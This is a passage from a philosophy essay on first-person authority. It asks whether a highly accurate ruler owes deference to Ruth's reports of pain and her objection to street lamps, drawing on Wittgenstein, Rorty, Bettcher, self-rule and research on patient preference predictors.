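Deference to people about their own minds may not depend on their knowing better. Parrott, in *Expressing First-Person Authority*, points out that if two mechanics know equally much about an engine, a customer has no more reason to defer to one than to the other. But the philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined a telepath who knew someone's beliefs and desires as reliably as that person did, and Ayer thought the person would still have the final say about them. Citing evidence also has a different effect. A mechanic who cites figures on broken timing belts becomes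 more believable, whereas someone who says "I believe a colleague is out to get me, because my therapist calls me paranoid and I keep watching people" becomes harder to defer to.

Parrott's own explanation is a form of agentialism, so it covers beliefs and intentions but not headaches. Parrott does not present these contrasts as conclusive. Ayer's telepath is also only as accurate as the person, whereas the ruler is more accurate. If Ruth keeps any standing against the ruler, it might come from the rules of language, from what people owe one another, or from her right to run her own life.

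### "No, you aren't"

If Ruth says "I'm in pain" and a neighbour answers "No, you aren't", the neighbour seems to have misunderstood how people talk about pain, not just guessed badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, that first-person authority consists mainly in social and linguistic norms of this kind. According to the *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000), Crispin Wright finds in Wittgenstein the idea that a person's authority is a basic constraint on what anyone should say about her mind, and does not come from her knowing it better.

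Several features of ordinary talk fit this. Wright (2012) observes in *Knowledge of Our Own Minds and Meanings* that if you say someone else is in pain, others can appropriately ask for your reasons, but philosophers commonly hold that the same request makes no sense when you say it of yourself. Norman Malcolm thought that the grammar of the word "pain" rules out some claims: "you can be mistaken as to whether I'm in pain, but I cannot". Tortoreto (2024) remarks in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* that Malcolm's point does not put the speaker in a better position to find out the truth. That makes the point attractive to Ruth, because the ruler cannot undermine a grammatical rule by showing that it knows more than she does.

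To explain why people treat avowals this way, Dorit Bar-On compares "I'm in pain" to a wince. Both come straight from the pain, with no judgement about oneself in between, so listeners presume that the avowal is true without asking what it is based on. Winokur defends a similar account, on which an avowal has authority because it displays the speaker's state, whether or not she knows she is in it. This authority depends on good conditions and can lapse if she is confused, has misspoken or does not understand the words.

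Bar-On's comparison explains why Ruth's neighbours should listen to her, but it does less to explain why the ruler should. If the ruler can already detect her pain, it doesn't need her to display it. If it detects no pain, it may suspect that her avowal is one of those that display nothing.

The more serious objection is that linguistic practices change. J. J. C. Smart, who thought sensations are brain processes, said that people had adopted a rule that normally "what Smith says goes" because they had no other test of what Smith was experiencing. Kurt Baier replied that a machine could at most show that Smith was lying, since a mistake about one's own pain is inconceivable.

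In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, Rorty (1965) took Smart's side with a story where scientists have found the same brain process in everyone who reports pain, and doctors relieve pain only by acting on the brain. A man called Jones then burns himself. He behaves as if he were in pain and a machine registers the process, but he sincerely thinks he feels none. He may have misjudged his sensation, or he may never have learned that people call this one "pain" too. Rorty argues that nothing would settle which it was. Other people could therefore set aside what Jones says by doubting his grasp of the word, without saying he misjudged his sensation. If Baier's principle leaves them free to do that, calling people infallible about their pains is "an empty compliment".

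Rorty then imagines children who learn the word "pain" from a portable machine that murmurs it in their ears whenever the right brain process occurs. At first, the right process is whichever one accompanies sincere reports from people who learned the word the old way. Later it is whichever one the machine responds to, much as a metre became whatever matches the standard metre. A doctor could then tell a sincere patient that her training had failed and that she didn't yet understand what pain was.

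In 1970 Rorty defined a belief as incorrigible, as Tortoreto quotes him, if there is no accepted procedure whose result would make it rational to believe the opposite. He applied this to reports of thoughts and sensations, but not of beliefs, emotions or intentions. Sikora, in *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory*, stresses that on this account people only *currently* treat such reports as incorrigible. *More On Incorrigibility*, a reply to Sikora, compares being mental to being a capital crime, a status that an act can lose when the law changes.

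Rorty seems right that no linguistic rule is guaranteed to last, but it is less clear that better instruments would give people a good reason to change this one. If the machine classified Jones's state as pain while he cheerfully said he was comfortable, the town could decide to call that state pain. But a painkiller would do nothing he wanted, and residents would soon need another word for the thing they want painkillers to stop. Rorty also concedes that one Jones would pose little threat to his imagined science, while many would pose a serious one. So if enough residents kept contradicting the machine, they could discredit it.

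But the rule gives Ruth very little protection, because it governs only how others may reply to her. A ruler could answer every complaint with "I'm sorry that you're in pain" and leave the lamps on without breaking the rule.

### Speaking for someone else

In *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority*, Talia Mae Bettcher (2009) argues that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender, and her argument covers what people do as well as what they say. She bases this authority on ethics, not superior knowledge. Turyn, in *Gender and First-Person Authority*, presents the reason as a dilemma. The claim that people, in principle, know their own minds well enough to deserve such authority is false, because people deceive themselves and make ordinary errors. But if the authority rests on how well people actually know themselves, somebody else may sometimes know better. Bettcher's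 solution is that people are entitled to speak for themselves. Telling someone what she feels or wants, against her own word, means trying to settle for her something she can settle herself.

In one of her examples, which Turyn retells with a couple called Aaron and Ben, Ben is tapping his foot while they are on a date. Aaron may ask whether Ben wants to go home, but if Ben says no, Aaron may not tell him that he really does. In a harsher example, a domestic abuser believes that his partner did something to spite him and forces her to confess. Even if he is right about her motive, he wrongs her by treating his own view of her mind as authoritative. So the wrong does not depend on who has the better evidence, and Ruth could make a similar complaint if the ruler announced that she didn't really care about the stars.

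Turyn thinks Bettcher asks for too little, because her norm concerns only behaviour. In one case, Chris is nonbinary and Dana, who doesn't believe that anyone is, avoids giving offence by using the pronouns Chris has asked for. Dana doesn't violate the norm, but Chris could reasonably feel hurt on finding out what Dana believes. Similarly, the ruler could enter "Ruth is in pain" in the public record but use its own, much lower estimate when it decides about the lamps.

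Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, explains why it is hard to forbid this on ethical grounds alone. Someone can accept a duty to speak and act considerately but object to a duty to believe things that the evidence doesn't support. A satisfactory account must therefore also show why people's claims about their own gender are good evidence, and Woollard argues that Bettcher's account can do so. In the trans communities that Bettcher describes, someone who says "I am a woman" is taking on a category rather than reporting a fact that others could check. The claim can fail if it doesn't fit how she lives and understands her life, but judging that takes detailed personal information that hardly any outsider has, since even a spouse has seen only part of her life.

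This defence is weaker against the ruler, which may have that information. As Woollard says, it is usually arrogant to presume to know a stranger's life better than she does, but it is not obviously arrogant if one really does know it better. Woollard also objects that digging into someone's life to check what she says about her gender is almost always a serious breach of privacy. That objection still applies, because the ruler could only have become such a good judge of Ruth by collecting everything about her.

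The duty not to reject what people say about themselves is not absolute either. *Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* argues that an unqualified duty would be too strong to be plausible. Bettcher allows that a therapist or a very close friend may sometimes question whether a person really loves their sibling.

But even a strong version of the duty would not get Ruth what she wants, because it protects what she says about herself, not what she demands from the town. When Ben says he wants to stay, Aaron has to accept that he does, but Aaron doesn't have to stay too. Likewise, when Ruth says she cares about the stars, the ruler must not contradict her or treat her as someone who doesn't care. Her demand to take down the lamps is a proposal about a street that other people use, and Bettcher's argument doesn't settle how the ruler should answer it. At most, the ruler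 has to weigh the accidents against the loss Ruth describes, not a smaller one that it attributes to her.

### Decisions that belong to a person

The claim of self-rule is a claim to make one's own decisions. A competent adult may refuse an operation even if her surgeon correctly predicts that she will regret it. She may also marry someone whom all her friends can see is wrong for her. They may warn her, but they may not choose for her, even if they have an excellent record of predicting unhappy marriages.

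One defence of this authority is that people care about running their own lives as well as about how those lives turn out. If the ruler chose Ruth's job, her friends and her husband, and chose better each time than she would have, she might be happier at sixty, but she would have had little part in making her life. Defenders of self-rule have to accept that some people will make terrible choices that a better judge could have prevented, at least when those people are adults who understand what they are choosing.

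Self-rule gives Ruth a good case for refusing an implant in her own head, and a reasonable one for refusing a lamp that lights only her bedroom. It does not give her a veto over street lamps, because she would then be deciding how much risk drivers and pedestrians must take, and they are entitled to self-rule too. Nearly all government policy affects other people in this way, so a right to decide one's own affairs cannot amount to a right to block policy.

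Self-rule can support a claim to a share in the decision. On this view, a town governs itself when its residents decide together, and Ruth has a claim to argue, to vote and to be outvoted. Suppose the ruler predicts that 70 per cent would vote for the lamps, cancels the vote as a waste of an evening, and installs them. The residents get what they would have chosen, but they have not made the decision. I think the town has lost more than a ceremony, though some people would disagree. Residents who hold a vote can also put a different question on the ballot or get rid of the ruler, and they can do neither if the ruler only predicts their answer to its own question.

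### Predicting what a patient would choose

In medicine, a prediction may stand in for a patient's choice. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Martin is unconscious after a stroke, and his doctors need to know whether he would want a ventilator. They would usually ask his brother to choose as Martin would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates do this. The studies described hypothetical illnesses to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and compared what the patient wanted with the surrogate's prediction. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

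The same three researchers suggested in 2007 that statistics might predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. They tried a crude rule, that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. In the scenarios tested, the rule and the surrogates were both right about 78 per cent of the time, although the rule used no information about the individual patient. A *patient preference predictor* would improve on this rule by using surveys of which treatments people with various characteristics prefer. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose adapting a language model to material from the patient's own life, such as their writing and earlier treatment decisions.

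That would be a kind of digital twin. The twins tested so far were tested on surveys and behavioural tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable with the surrogates' 68 per cent. They are weak at identifying who differs from the average, which would matter a great deal here because patients with unusual wishes are the ones who most need an accurate prediction.

In the surrogate studies, a prediction counts as accurate if it matches what people say about an imagined illness, usually while they can still speak for themselves. Martin's doctors could use a predictor with a perfect score to learn what he would have said last year. He might feel differently about a ventilator after a week on one, and the studies can't show whether he would.

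Most of the ethical objections concern autonomy. *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Sharadin 2018) connects the proposal with people's unease about convicting someone on statistics alone, as in the case of the crowd that smashed the street lamps. Martin is not making a choice if a computer reports that 80 per cent of men like him would refuse. *The Patient Preference Predictor and the Objection from Higher-Order Preferences* (Mainz 2023) raises a different problem, which is that people have preferences about how others decide for them. Martin might want his brother to decide even if his brother is more likely than the computer to get it wrong.

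Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022), in *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor*, conclude that objections from autonomy do not justify rejecting the predictor. The best point in its favour is that Martin cannot choose at the moment, so the computer would replace or inform his brother's guess, not Martin's decision. His brother may also be relying on what men of Martin's age tend to want, whereas a personalised predictor would at least use evidence about Martin himself. Mainz's objection is harder to answer this way, but it suggests a remedy, which is to ask people in advance whether they want a computer involved and to do as they say.

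Supporters offer the predictor for patients who cannot decide and have left no clear instructions. If Martin wakes up, understands his situation and refuses the ventilator, his refusal settles the matter, even if the predictor gave a 95 per cent probability that he would accept. A clear written instruction that covered the situation would also override the prediction. Cases in between are harder. Martin might be awake but too confused to weigh the options, and push away a mask that he was predicted to want. His doctors could reasonably use the prediction to estimate what he would choose with a clear head. But it would not measure how much the mask is distressing him now, and they should try to relieve that distress either way.

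So the case for the predictor depends on the patient being unable to say what they want. It does not support a ruler using the same technique on Ruth, who is awake, competent and writing letters.

### "Should be respected"

In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain revised its definition of pain and attached six notes, one of which is "A person's report of an experience as pain should be respected." The note gives no reason for this, and each of the grounds above would support a somewhat different version of that principle.

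The linguistic rule would explain why a doctor shouldn't reply "No, you aren't", but "respected" sounds like more than a rule of conversation. The rule also fits poorly with another of the notes, which says that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain. The association evidently thinks pain can exist whether or not anyone reports it, so it must be asking for more than respect for the report.

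Self-rule explains why a patient may refuse a treatment for pain, but it doesn't apply to the patient's report of pain, since nobody decides to have a headache. Bettcher's argument fits better. Many people with chronic pain have spent years being told that they are exaggerating, and a doctor who overrides their word wrongs them even when the doctor is right. The argument also explains why the note would still make sense if someone built a reliable pain detector. But the note probably appeals to people partly because nobody has built one. As long as researchers judge every other measure against patients' reports, doctors have an ordinary, evidential reason to take those reports seriously.

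A doctor can respect a patient's report of pain without accepting the patient's theory of its cause or prescribing the drug the patient asks for. Similarly, the ruler can accept that the lamps give Ruth a headache every night and still keep them on for the sake of the people they save.

All of this gives the ruler reasons to heed Ruth even if it learns nothing from her objection. These reasons concern how to treat her, not whether its judgement of the lamps is correct. A surgeon who accepts a patient's refusal has not learned that the operation would have failed. Similarly, if Ruth refuses a lamp that shines only into her bedroom, the ruler can take it down for that reason and still believe, perhaps correctly, that she would have been content by spring.
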